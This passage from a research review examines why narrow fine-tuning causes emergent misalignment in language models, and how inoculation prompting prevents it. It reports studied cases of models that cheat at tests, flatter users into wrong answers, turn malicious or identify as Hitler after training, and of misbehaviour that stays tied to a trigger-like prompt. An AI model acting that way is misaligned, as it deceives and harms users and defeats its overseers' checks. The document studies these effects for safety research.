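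The loss function may also penalize a gate that sometimes fails. Suppose a narrow solution recognizes 95 percent of the training questions as medical and gives their training answers a probability of 0.9, but gives the answers to the other 5 percent a probability of only 0.01. A general solution gives every training answer a probability of 0.85. The narrow solution has a slightly higher average probability, 0.856, but its average loss is 0.33 nats, compared with 0.16 for the general one. This is because the few very improbable answers add more to the loss than the slightly higher probability on the others removes. It is not known whether real adapters miss that many medical questions, although questions about diet or exercise could be hard to classify.

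### Does a small adapter force a broad change?

Alternatively, LoRA itself may cause the misalignment. A small adapter may lack the capacity to learn a new skill such as writing insecure code, so training instead amplifies a trait the model already has. If so, misalignment should be rare at very low ranks, where the adapter learns little, and at very high ranks, where it can learn the task directly.

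The research organization FAR.AI tested this in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds for each. As the rank rose, the loss on new code examples fell steadily, while misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50 and then declined. This matches the prediction, but the evidence is weak. Only about 2 percent of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, where the constraint should hardly matter.

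Later results conflict on how adapter rank and full fine-tuning affect misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports more misalignment at rank 1 than at rank 64 wherever both adapters learned the task. In one Qwen model, full fine-tuning caused broad misalignment in at most 1.8 percent of answers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that misalignment increased from rank 4 to rank 128, and that rates were 17 to 37 percent after full fine-tuning on harmful datasets. Turner and colleagues also found rates of up to 36 percent after full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

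Differences in models, data and learning rates could contribute to this disagreement. Changing the rank often changes the effective size of the training steps too, so a sweep over ranks may not isolate the effect of capacity. But the high rates after full fine-tuning show that misalignment doesn't require a small adapter. In the trait-space study, the model's traits drifted in a similar direction at different ranks, even as the amount of misalignment changed, so rank may affect the size of the drift more than its direction.

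### What the memory view leaves open

In both views, a rank-one adapter adds b(a·k) to the layer's output for key k. In the memory view, training builds a and b from keys and errors. Because b starts at zero, the first step changes only b, which becomes a sum of the training examples' write signals −g, each weighted by a·k. After that, a also starts to move, along a weighted sum of the training keys. If those keys share a large component with other keys, the adapter writes to that shared component and changes the output for many other inputs.

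This explains why the adapter affects answers to unrelated questions, but not why it makes those answers malicious. The memory view doesn't imply that a direction that produces bad medical advice will also produce contempt for humanity on other topics. Pretraining determined how the later layers respond to b, and the memory view doesn't explain that response.

In the steering-vector experiments, the narrow and general versions read their inputs in the same way, because a steering vector has no a. The general version was still more efficient and more stable. Neither key overlap nor a faulty gate inside the adapter can explain this, so the difference must come from b and the layers that process it. Soligo and colleagues found that the general direction also influences the model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow one does, which suggests that the later layers already use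 it heavily.

The concept view also doesn't explain which concept fine-tuning will use. Even if training tends to move the model along a direction it already uses, the model represents a huge number of concepts, and bad medical advice could have moved it toward incompetence, sarcasm or fiction instead of malice. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, even the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. It is hard to see why training on good answers would move a model toward malice.

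Minegishi and others proposed a third account in 2026, based on the geometry of superposition. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap. Strengthening one feature then also strengthens the features that overlap with it. For example, if bad medical advice has the direction (1, 0) and general malice has the direction (0.6, 0.8), adding one unit of the first adds 0.6 units of the second. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi and others compared the training data with a harmful direction and confirmed that shared geometry pushes the model's output toward harm.

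This is crosstalk between values instead of keys. The formula for gradient overlap, (u·u′)(k·q), includes both, so superposition would let the memory view explain part of what b does. Superposition also predicts that spillover varies gradually with the similarity of the features, which fits Li and colleagues' mixed cosines better than a single shared direction does. But it still relies on pretraining to explain why bad medical advice and malice ended up close together.

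*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, across six synthetic tasks, the better a model had learned to do a task properly, the more training on bad answers in one subject made it misbehave in others. The paper suggests that well-learned tasks rely on computations shared across subjects, which supports the concept view. But the memory view would predict the same result, because a model that knows a task well should also find bad answers more surprising, leading to larger writes and more spillover.

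The views differ more clearly on which questions should get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. If training only switched on a general concept, a question's similarity to the training data should not matter much. Li and colleagues tested this with 822 prompts from real users that left room for a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal vector for each prompt was from the average vector for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

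That figure overstates how predictable a single prompt is, because the researchers averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. When they instructed the original models to act evil, harmful answers showed no consistent relation to distance from the training data. The effects of fine-tuning were strongest near the training data, as the overlap prediction requires, so fine-tuning did not simply switch on a general evil persona.

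Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in the activations. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the two. Overlap explained about 84 percent of the variation in this similarity at the middle of the network but only 26 percent at the last layer, compared with 3 to 4 percent for overlap with random directions. Overlap can therefore help predict which prompts fine-tuning on a narrow dataset will affect, but it does not explain why the effects are malicious.

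## Does the size of an update track how surprising the data are?

One way to test whether larger errors produce larger updates is to check whether surprising data move the weights further. The test has to distinguish surprise, error, and the total change needed to learn a token, which are three different quantities.

### Surprise, step size and total change

Suppose a model gives one training token a probability of 0.1 and another a probability of 0.00001, and training should raise both to 0.9. The log-odds of a token with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

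| | Probability 0.1 | Probability 0.00001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 2.3 nats | 11.5 nats | 5.0 |
| Error on the correct token | 0.9 | 0.99999 | 1.1 |
| Change in log-odds needed to reach 0.9 | 4.4 | 13.7 | 3.1 |

Because the errors are similar, the first gradient steps are almost equal, and the difference builds up over later steps. The first token's log-odds have to rise from −2.2 to 2.2, and the second token's from −11.5 to 2.2. For any very surprising token, the log-odds have to rise by roughly the surprise plus 2.2.

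Suppose each step raises the log-odds by a tenth of the current error. After 10 steps, the log-odds have risen by 0.85 for the first token and 1.0 for the second. After 100 steps, they have risen by 4.0 and 9.8. The first token reaches a probability of 0.9 after about 130 steps and the second after about 225. Surprise should therefore show in the total change in log-odds rather than in a single step.

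The size of a single update levels off in the same way in real language models as tokens become more surprising. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that the gradient norm over all of a model's parameters is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token.

The size of an update also depends on the length of the key. In a single matrix, doubling the key's length doubles the size of the first write but quadruples its effect on the output, because the lookup multiplies the write by the key again. The total update needed to learn the token is therefore half as large.

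### What breaks the link in practice

Data can be surprising without containing anything to learn. Suppose a prompt asks for a random digit, and all ten digits follow it equally often. If a model gives each digit a probability of 0.1, every example has a surprise of 2.3 nats and an error of 0.9, just like the first token in the table. But the errors point in different directions and cancel when averaged over many examples. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) splits the output layer's gradient into a part caused by the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the data's, and a part caused by the randomness of the labels. Late in training, larger batches give smaller gradients, as expected if most of the remaining gradient comes from label randomness.

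Adam weakens the link further, because the size of its first step hardly depends on the error. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a learning rate of 0.00002, the first step has a size of 0.08. After 100 such steps, the update reaches a size of 8.2 if each weight keeps moving in the same direction, but only about 0.8 if each weight moves up or down at random. The size of an update under Adam therefore depends less on how large the errors are than on how long they keep pushing the weights in the same direction. Surprising tokens can still cause larger updates, because their errors persist for more steps.

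Adam's steps shrink as the errors shrink, but only while its running average still includes the earlier, larger gradients. That average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps at one common setting and only the last 20 at another.

In LoRA, the size of an update also depends on the adapter's rank and scaling factor. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* that, under plain gradient descent with random gradients, the mean squared entry of a standard adapter's update at first grows only r/m times as fast as in full fine-tuning, where r is the rank and m is the length of the input vector. With a rank of 8 and input vectors of 4,096 numbers, the update's Frobenius norm would be about 23 times smaller after the same number of steps. They also proved that the scaling factor, a constant that multiplies BA, is interchangeable with a learning rate. In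 a standard adapter, doubling the scaling factor has the same effect as doubling B's learning rate under Adam, or quadrupling that rate under plain gradient descent.

Weight decay pulls weights toward zero at every step, so it adds changes that no example caused. In full fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.1, 1,000 steps shrink the pretrained weights by 0.2 percent. In LoRA, decay acts on A and B, so it shrinks the update rather than the pretrained weights.

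So we can learn little about the data by comparing the norms of two updates unless the rank, scaling, learning rate, number of steps and decay are the same.

### The low-perplexity training study

The most direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025). Wu and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on a small set of Python programming problems, with answers from different sources. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so a perplexity of 4.83 corresponds to about 1.6 nats per token, and 1.16 to about 0.15 nats.

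One version of the data used the human-written answers, and another used the model's rephrasing of those answers in its own style. For a third, the model wrote up to 32 answers of its own to each problem, and the researchers kept a correct one with low perplexity. They also tried masking, in which they trained on the human-written answers but ignored every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4). This removed about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens.

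| Training answers | Perplexity | Size of update | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.83 | 17.75 | −34.7% |
| Rephrased by the model | 1.69 | 7.31 | −5.3% |
| Written by the model | 1.16 | 6.53 | +3.1% |
| Human-written, surprising tokens masked | not given | 0.55 | −0.2% |

The memory view predicts this order. A separate analysis compared the updates after 164 steps with identical hyperparameters. In the attention output matrices of layers 17 to 32, training on human-written answers produced updates with larger singular values and a higher effective rank than training on the model's own answers. The larger singular values are evidence of larger updates at an equal number of steps, because the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

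The sizes in the table are harder to interpret. In another comparison in the paper, training on the human-written answers with no weight decay and only light dropout (randomly switching off 5 percent of the adapter's inputs) gave an update of size 0.75 instead of 17.75. Light dropout is unlikely to shrink an update 24-fold. Wu and colleagues chose the models for that comparison from checkpoints between 50 and 300 steps, so the number of steps probably differed, and perhaps other settings did too. Such differences may also explain why the masked update, at 0.55, is one-twelfth the size of the update from the model's own, very unsurprising answers.

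The result for a second model, Gemma 2 IT 2B, is mixed. Training on its own answers gave an update of 4.03, compared with 5.69 for the human-written answers, but the rephrased answers gave 5.78. The training sets also differ in content. Llama solved only 57 percent of the training problems, so the set of its own answers covered 213 problems instead of 374, presumably the easier ones.

The forgetting results are much clearer than the size results. After training on the human-written answers, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 72.6 to 18.5 percent. When the model was trained on its own answers instead, accuracy rose to 78.4 percent, and with masked training it rose to 75.4 percent. Accuracy was still 77.0 percent when Wu and colleagues trained only on the model's incorrect answers, so the benefit did not come from the answers being correct.

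Masking the most surprising tokens preserved performance on other tasks better than masking as many random ones, so the benefit did not come only from training on less data. Llama's average on other tasks barely changed when the most surprising quarter of the tokens was masked, but it fell by 40 percent when a random quarter was masked. The difference was smaller on Gemma, where masking random tokens reduced the drop from 38 to 9 percent and masking the most surprising ones eliminated it.

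A high learning rate accounts for part of the damage. When Wu and colleagues cut the learning rate to 1/200 of its usual value, training Llama on the human-written answers improved its programming slightly and reduced its average score on other tasks by only 1.6 percent.

These results also show that the size of an update does not always predict how much the model forgets. Gemma's updates from human-written and rephrased answers were almost equally large, but its performance on other tasks fell by 38 percent after training on the human-written answers and by 3 percent after training on the rephrased ones. On Llama, the researchers used regularization to keep updates from the human-written answers between 0.54 and 0.75, about the size of the masked update. Performance on other tasks still fell by 3.5 to 11.2 percent, and the smallest of these updates did the most damage. Protected edits can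 also be larger than unprotected ones and still do less harm. Masking therefore probably did more than make the update smaller.

### Update sizes when other things change

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-9B-Base for 140 steps on either its own solutions to mathematics problems or those of gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model. When every solution appeared once, the update was 0.69 percent of the size of the adapted weights for the model's own solutions and 0.80 percent for the stronger model's. In another version, training returned to the same few hundred problems about eight times, with a different solution each time, and the update was 0.65 percent for the model's own solutions and 1.17 percent for the stronger model's. Another model's solutions are presumably more surprising, so both differences are in the predicted direction.

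Repetition had a much larger effect. When Sheikh trained the model on 579 of its own solutions about eight times each, the update reached 2.40 percent, 3.5 times as large as when it saw each solution once. The update grew from 0.25 percent after 20 steps to 0.75 percent after 60 and 2.40 percent after 140. This does not fit well with a simple version of the size prediction, in which the errors and the writes should shrink as repeated text becomes less surprising on every pass. Sheikh guesses that the same texts keep giving the same gradients, which add up instead of partly cancelling. That fits the calculation for Adam, in which agreement between steps matters more than the size of the errors.

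LoRA probably amplifies the effect. A change in A alters BA in proportion to the current size of B, and repetition roughly doubled the size of B. When Sheikh then trained the same adapters on unrelated instructions, the weights of the adapter trained on repeated solutions moved about 1.6 times as far as those of the adapter trained on each solution once. When both models started with new adapters instead, the difference was at most 5 percent. The size of an update can therefore depend on the adapter's earlier training as well as the new data.

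Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, reports sizes for full fine-tuning with the same optimizer settings on very different kinds of text. These are the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Training text | Steps | Mean training loss | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to instructions | 1,840 | 1.00 | 10.4 |
| Wikipedia | 1,910 | 2.23 | 12.1 |
| Wikipedia in scrambled word order | 1,920 | 5.40 | 12.3 |
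| Python code | 680 | 1.11 | 6.3 |
| Python code, longer training | 1,820 | 1.13 | 10.1 |

Scrambled text had more than five times the loss of instruction answers, but training on it produced an update only 18 percent larger. In a second small model, SmolLM2-360M, the update was 40 percent larger. The number of steps mattered more. Training on code for 2.7 times as many steps made the update 1.6 times as large, about as expected if successive steps point in mostly unrelated directions.

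These results show that a high loss alone adds little to the size of an update under Adam, but learning a surprising fact could still take a large update. Scrambled text is an extreme case, because learning its word frequencies is the only way to predict it better. Mean training loss is also an imperfect measure of surprise, because it averages over the whole run instead of measuring the model before training.

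Altaf also trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. In a control run, the preferred and rejected answers were swapped in a random half of the pairs, so there was no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the two properly trained models chose the preferred answer 65 and 74 percent of the time, while the control model was at chance. All three updates had a size of 1.37, so in these runs the size didn't depend on whether there was a consistent preference to learn.

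Altaf's rank results conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that more surprising data produce updates of higher effective rank. Altaf's scrambled text gave the most concentrated update, with 9 percent of its squared norm in a single direction, compared with about 4 percent for ordinary text. Altaf used full fine-tuning on much smaller models, and has no explanation for the concentration. Measures of rank that count singular values above a cutoff also depend heavily on the cutoff chosen. If the cutoff is a fixed number, a larger update will have a higher effective rank simply because it is larger.

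### Counting the weights that change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, counted how many weights stayed the same to within 0.00001 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on answers it had generated itself left 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning of a Llama model left only 7 percent unchanged. DPO left 81 percent unchanged in a model that had already trained on similar data, but 7 to 8 percent in models that had not. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training a model on text close to what it would write itself requires little change to its weights.

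This agrees with the size prediction, but the models and training recipes differed, and a count of changed weights does not measure the norm of the update. Rounding also affects the count, because many models store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot register very small changes. In Altaf's first runs, which used this format during training, rounding alone kept 77 to 98 percent of the weights from changing. The unchanged weights in Mukherjee and colleagues' models may also have received updates too small to register. Small errors could produce such updates, but so could a low learning rate.

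Mukherjee and colleagues also observed cancellation directly. In one model trained by reinforcement learning, 20 percent of the weights ended up changed, and another 8 percent changed during training but returned to their starting values.

### Large errors that training does not remove

Inferring total change from surprise assumes that the model eventually learns the example. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) found many examples that the model does not learn. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each tracked example had labels from 100 people, so Steele could separate examples on which people agreed from contested ones.

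In one model, the contested examples produced gradients about 3.9 times as large as those from the clear examples. Yet under LoRA, the loss on contested examples rose during training in all six models tested, while the loss on clear examples generally fell. Under full fine-tuning, the loss fell for both groups. Training on the full distribution of people's labels instead of the majority label made no difference, so wrong labels probably didn't cause the rise in loss.

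Steele attributes the rise to the low rank of the adapter, which may not be able to fit both groups at once. The gradients of the two groups stayed well aligned under LoRA, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so simple cancellation between the groups does not explain the rise. However, Steele used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning. According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, an adapter then moves much less than the full weights would, so training it longer or at a higher learning rate might have fitted the contested examples too. Under either explanation, a large initial error on an example does not guarantee a large change in the model's prediction for it.

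### A regression that would test the prediction

There is little direct evidence that surprise increases update size. It consists mainly of one comparison of singular values in part of one model, a set of norms that may come from different training settings, and a few differences between a model's own text and someone else's. None of these studies measured each token's surprise before training and used it to predict update size while holding the other influences fixed.

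An experiment could do this by pairing the same prompts with different answers. For each prompt, the researcher would choose answers to which the original model gives probabilities of about 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001, and train a separate copy of the model on the answers at each probability level. At the start of training, the keys at the end of the prompts would be identical across the copies, while the surprise would differ by known amounts. Single-token answers would keep later tokens from complicating the comparison.

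For a single matrix with orthogonal keys, the memory view even gives a formula. If Dᵢ is the change in log-odds needed to learn token i, then

‖ΔW‖² ≈ c × Σ (Dᵢ / ‖kᵢ‖)²

where c depends on the output vectors. Across many runs, one could therefore fit

log ‖ΔW‖ = β₀ + β₁ log D + β₂ log K + β₃ log C + noise

Here D is the root-mean-square change needed, and K is the typical key length. C measures how much the examples' first gradients agree, and equals the length of their sum divided by the sum of their lengths. Shuffling answers among prompts or giving many prompts the same answer would change C.

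The researcher would train on each set of answers for a fixed number of steps and, in a separate run, until the model gives every answer a probability of 0.9. They would also compare plain gradient descent with Adam, keeping the rank, scaling and learning rate the same and using no weight decay. If the memory view is right, β₁ should be close to 1 and β₂ close to −1 under plain gradient descent when training continues to the target probability. After a single step, D should add almost nothing once the regression includes the length of the error. Agreement between examples should make the update larger after a fixed number of steps, because the steps add up, but smaller when training stops at the target, because one write then serves many examples.

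Except for DPO, Altaf's runs each took at most four hours on a single small graphics card, so dozens of runs on a small model would be feasible. If β₁ were near zero even when the model was trained with plain gradient descent and learned every answer, the size prediction would be wrong. If β₁ were near 1 in that setting but near zero under Adam, the memory view would describe the individual writes correctly, but a developer using Adam could not predict an update's size from how surprising the data are.

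## Does surprising data spill over more, and does removing the surprise help?

Developers care about the size of an update mainly because it may change other answers. In a simple memory, a more surprising example should spill over more. Raising a word's probability to 0.9 means raising its log-odds by 4.4 if it starts at 0.1, and by 13.7 if it starts at 0.00001. At another input with a key overlap of 0.3, the word's log-odds rise by 1.3 in the first case and 4.1 in the second, so its odds grow about fourfold and 60-fold, respectively.

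### The Outlandish experiments

Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this relationship with Outlandish, their dataset of 1,320 short texts. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods (for example, "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis"). The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words, so the same keyword is easy to predict in some texts and very surprising in others.

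They trained a separate copy of the model on each text. The text took one of the eight places in every batch for 20 consecutive batches of instruction data, or 40 of Wikipedia text. They then calculated two scores:

memorization = P_after(keyword | its own text) / P_before(keyword | its own text)

priming = average of P_after(keyword | test prompt) / P_before(keyword | test prompt)

The test prompts share the keyword's theme but are unrelated to the text. When the keyword is a colour, for example, one prompt is an unfinished sentence about the colour of sand for the model to complete.

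Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length, its readability, the model's loss on the whole text and the probability of the keyword. Keyword probability had the highest average correlation with the logarithm of the priming score. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 (a surprise of 6.9 nats) caused priming, while more probable ones caused very little. The pattern held for two sizes of PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2, Gemma 2B and Llama 7B. In PaLM 2 it appeared after just three presentations of a text, one every 20 batches.

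The priming score is a ratio, so it can exaggerate small effects. A keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100, although the model will still almost never use it. But Sun and colleagues also sampled text from PaLM 2 and found that higher priming scores went with more frequent use of the keyword. Rare keywords can't explain the correlation either, because it appears among texts with the same keyword, which share their test prompts and so have the same P_before.

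Several details fit the memory view. The loss on the whole text predicted priming less well than the keyword's own probability did. The direction prediction implies this, because errors at other words push the model toward those words. Priming was much weaker, though still present, when the test prompts came from a different theme, as the overlap prediction implies. When Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, keyword probability had a much weaker relation to priming, so the relation seems to come mostly from the change in the weights.

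The threshold fits less well, because in the calculation above the logarithm of the priming score rises almost linearly with surprise, and priming doesn't begin suddenly at any point.

### Two results that trouble a simple memory

If spillover is a fraction of what the model learns about the text itself, priming and memorization should rise together. They did in PaLM 2 over the first five training steps, but not in Llama or Gemma. The instruction-tuned PaLM 2 also differed significantly from the original, although the two have the same architecture. Whether priming and memorization rise together therefore seems to depend on a model's earlier training.

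Differences in key overlap between texts could hide the coupling, because each text would then have its own ratio of priming to memorization. But such differences should also have weakened the link between keyword probability and priming, which held in both models. Surprising keywords may come with keys that overlap more with the test prompts. To make "haggis" probable, a text has to mention something specific, such as Scotland. A text with no such hint conveys little more than that a food comes next, which is also all that the test prompts convey. Sun and colleagues did not measure key overlap, and they write that the mechanism "still eludes us".

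Sun and colleagues also discovered by accident that pruning the weight changes after training reduces priming. When they set the largest 8 percent of the changes to zero and kept the rest, priming fell by a median of 96 percent in PaLM 2, about 70 percent in Gemma and about 50 percent in Llama. Memorization stayed largely intact, and the model's predictions of Wikipedia text did not get worse. Removing the largest 4 percent reduced priming only mildly.

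This can still fit the idea that one write causes both the learning and the spillover, because a write can have separable parts. Suppose a text's key has one component of 3, which all colour prompts share, and 100 components of 0.5 that are specific to this text. A write along this key changes the output for the text in proportion to 9 + 25 = 34, and the output for another colour prompt in proportion to 9. Removing the largest component from the write leaves 25 for the text and 0 for the other prompt.

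This explanation is incomplete at best. If we keep only the largest entry, the text should retain only 9 of the 34 units it gained. But when Sun and colleagues kept only the largest 15 percent of the changes in PaLM 2, both memorization and priming survived. They also trained with Adam, which does not necessarily make the largest changes to the weights with the largest gradients.

### Spreading the surprise over several words

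Sun and colleagues tested whether surprise causes priming or only correlates with it by rewriting texts so that the keyword became easier to predict. One text describes a ripe banana as vermilion. The rewritten version first calls the banana bright red-orange, then adds that vermilion is a more accurate word. They call intermediate words like "red-orange" stepping stones.

The researchers rewrote the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. Priming fell by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and about 50 percent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Because the researchers had chosen the most extreme texts, priming could have fallen partly because it returned to more typical values. But selection alone does not explain the result, because two other kinds of rewriting, paraphrases with reordered sentences and lists of consequences,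 reduced priming less in PaLM 2.

However, the rewriting may reduce the overlap between keys as well as the error. The text before "vermilion" now introduces it as a more exact name for red-orange, so the model's key there is probably quite different from its key for a question about the colour of sand. The rewriting also moves some of the surprise to "red-orange". Because the priming score counts only the original keyword, it would miss the change if the model began to describe sand as red-orange.

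### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Another way to make data less surprising is to keep the answers and change the prompts. Two groups published this method in October 2025, both calling it inoculation prompting. The developer trains the model on prompts that include an instruction to behave in the unwanted way, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

Suppose the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters, and the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. Without an instruction, the model might give a Spanish opening word a probability of 0.001, so the error is 0.999. If the prompt tells the model to speak Spanish, that probability might be 0.95 and the error only 0.05. The capitals are still as surprising as before, so most of the remaining error comes from them, and most of the write to the weights teaches the model to use capitals.

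*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained models on answers to school mathematics problems written in Spanish and in capital letters, then tested them on unrelated questions. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B later answered in English in capital letters 75 percent of the time under a neutral prompt that also asked it to be concise. When the training prompt asked for capitals, it answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization 96 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 also dropped whichever behaviour the training prompt had requested, although it learned the capitals less well when that prompt asked for Spanish.

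They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, solutions that cheat at tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music, each of which causes emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For example, a model trained this way on insecure code still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

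The prompt's wording made a large difference. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one without that mention did not. Calling the assistant malicious worked much better than calling it evil. In an experiment on a hidden preference for owls, a prompt about hating owls kept the model from learning to love them, whereas a prompt about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the training data make the word "owl" more prominent. If so, a prompt may only need to make the right tokens likely, whatever attitude it expresses.

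*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can predict which prompts will work. It compared how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour in the original model with how well the prompt kept the model from learning that behaviour during training.

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
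| Agreeing with a user's wrong calculation | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Higher ratings for reviews that mention ambience | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Harassing replies in online debates | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |

The memory view predicts these positive correlations, since a prompt that strongly elicits the behaviour leaves less error. In a fifth test, none of the prompts made the Qwen 2 base model write code that cheats, yet all four cheating prompts protected it better than a safety instruction added only at test time. With two of them, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, even though every training solution was a cheat. A prompt may have reduced the surprise without visibly changing the samples, for instance by raising the probability of a cheating solution from one in a million to one in a thousand. The first gradient steps would then be almost as large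 as before, but the total change needed would be smaller.

Inoculation is also limited to preventing a model from learning a behavior. In the second group's agreement test, a model counted as improved if it stopped endorsing wrong answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on a rebuilt version of the test, inoculated models rarely gave a genuine correction. A smaller error would stop training from making the model more agreeable, but would not teach it to correct people.

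### A smaller error or a different key

In the memory view, inoculation could reduce spillover by shrinking the error. But the added instruction also changes the training key, so inoculation could instead work by reducing that key's overlap with the keys of ordinary questions. The model would then learn the unwanted behaviour in full but tie it to the instruction, which Riché and Warncke call conditionalization. Their paper, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, reports that even a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can stop a behaviour from spreading to conversations without that prompt. Varying the prompt's wording across examples restored some of the wanted behaviour, but often brought back the unwanted behaviour too. The size of the effect depended strongly on the setup, and Riché and Warncke could not determine it exactly.

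Other experiments show that inoculated models do learn something tied to the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on data that would normally make them identify as Hitler, but with a prompt that asked for the answer of a well-known 20th-century person. These models never identified as Hitler without a prompt. They did so 90 percent of the time with the training prompt, but not when the word "well-known" was left out. The training prompt fits thousands of people, so it probably removed little of the surprise and worked mainly by changing the key.

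In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) measured something close to key overlap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The trained model gave misaligned answers 48.1 percent of the time with that prompt and 1.2 percent of the time without a system prompt. For many other prompts, they then compared the model's internal vector just before the answer with the average vector from training. Prompts with more similar vectors tended to bring back more misalignment, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 in this model and 0.77 in a larger one. Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51 in the same two models.

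The difference was larger in a test with capital letters, where the internal vectors gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 and the wording gave −0.24 and −0.19. These correlations come from the layers that predicted best, and they do not prove that the similarity causes the behaviour to return. But the overlap prediction implies such correlations if inoculation leaves part of the write at the training prompt's key. Overlap could also explain an odd result from Tan and colleagues, whose inoculated model gave misaligned answers when told that it writes secure code. The instruction is harmless, but its key may lie close to those of the insecure-code examples.

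Two results on how developers assign prompts also suggest that the key matters. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found better protection when the training prompt was drawn from a smaller set, which we would expect if a fixed prompt makes it easier to tie the behaviour to the prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) used the inoculation prompt only for examples with the unwanted behaviour and gave clean examples a neutral prompt. On average over six setups, the models kept more of the wanted behaviour and showed less of the unwanted one. Training on the clean examples writes the wanted behaviour at the neutral key and corrects errors that spill over there from the other examples.

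### Evidence that the smaller error matters too

The key does not seem to be the whole explanation, because then any distinctive prompt should work. In most of Wichers and colleagues' tests, instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour did much worse than relevant ones. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that relevant prompts protected more than placebos. In three models, a strong relevant prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent, and some of the protection remained when the prompt was present at test time. If the model had merely tied the full behaviour to the training prompt, restoring that prompt should have removed all the protection.

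Tan and colleagues varied how surprising the training answers were while keeping the prompt the same. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob". When they then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice", it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the German answers were surprising, and the same training made the model speak German as Bob too. However, the first stage also taught the model to distinguish Alice from Bob, which may have separated their keys.

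A sharper test comes from an equation in the appendix of Wichers and colleagues:

learned change without the prompt = c × (level in the training answers − level the prompt already elicits)

This is the delta rule applied to a whole behaviour. The term in brackets is the error, and c is the share of the change that carries over when the prompt is gone. Suppose the training answers score 60 out of 100 for brevity, but the prompt already makes the original model score 80. With c = 1, training on these brief answers should make the model 20 points less brief without the prompt. Conditionalization alone would make c small but not predict this reversal.

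Wichers and colleagues tested the equation on GPT-4.1 mini with 32 combinations of training answers, prompts and measured traits. They found that c was consistently close to 1, falling slightly for large changes, and they observed a reversal of the predicted kind. The equation also explains a failure in which a prompt for playful answers stopped the model from learning empathy, because the prompt already elicited both traits. However, the training and test prompts in this experiment were very similar, so their keys probably overlapped much more than those of a malicious assistant and an ordinary one.

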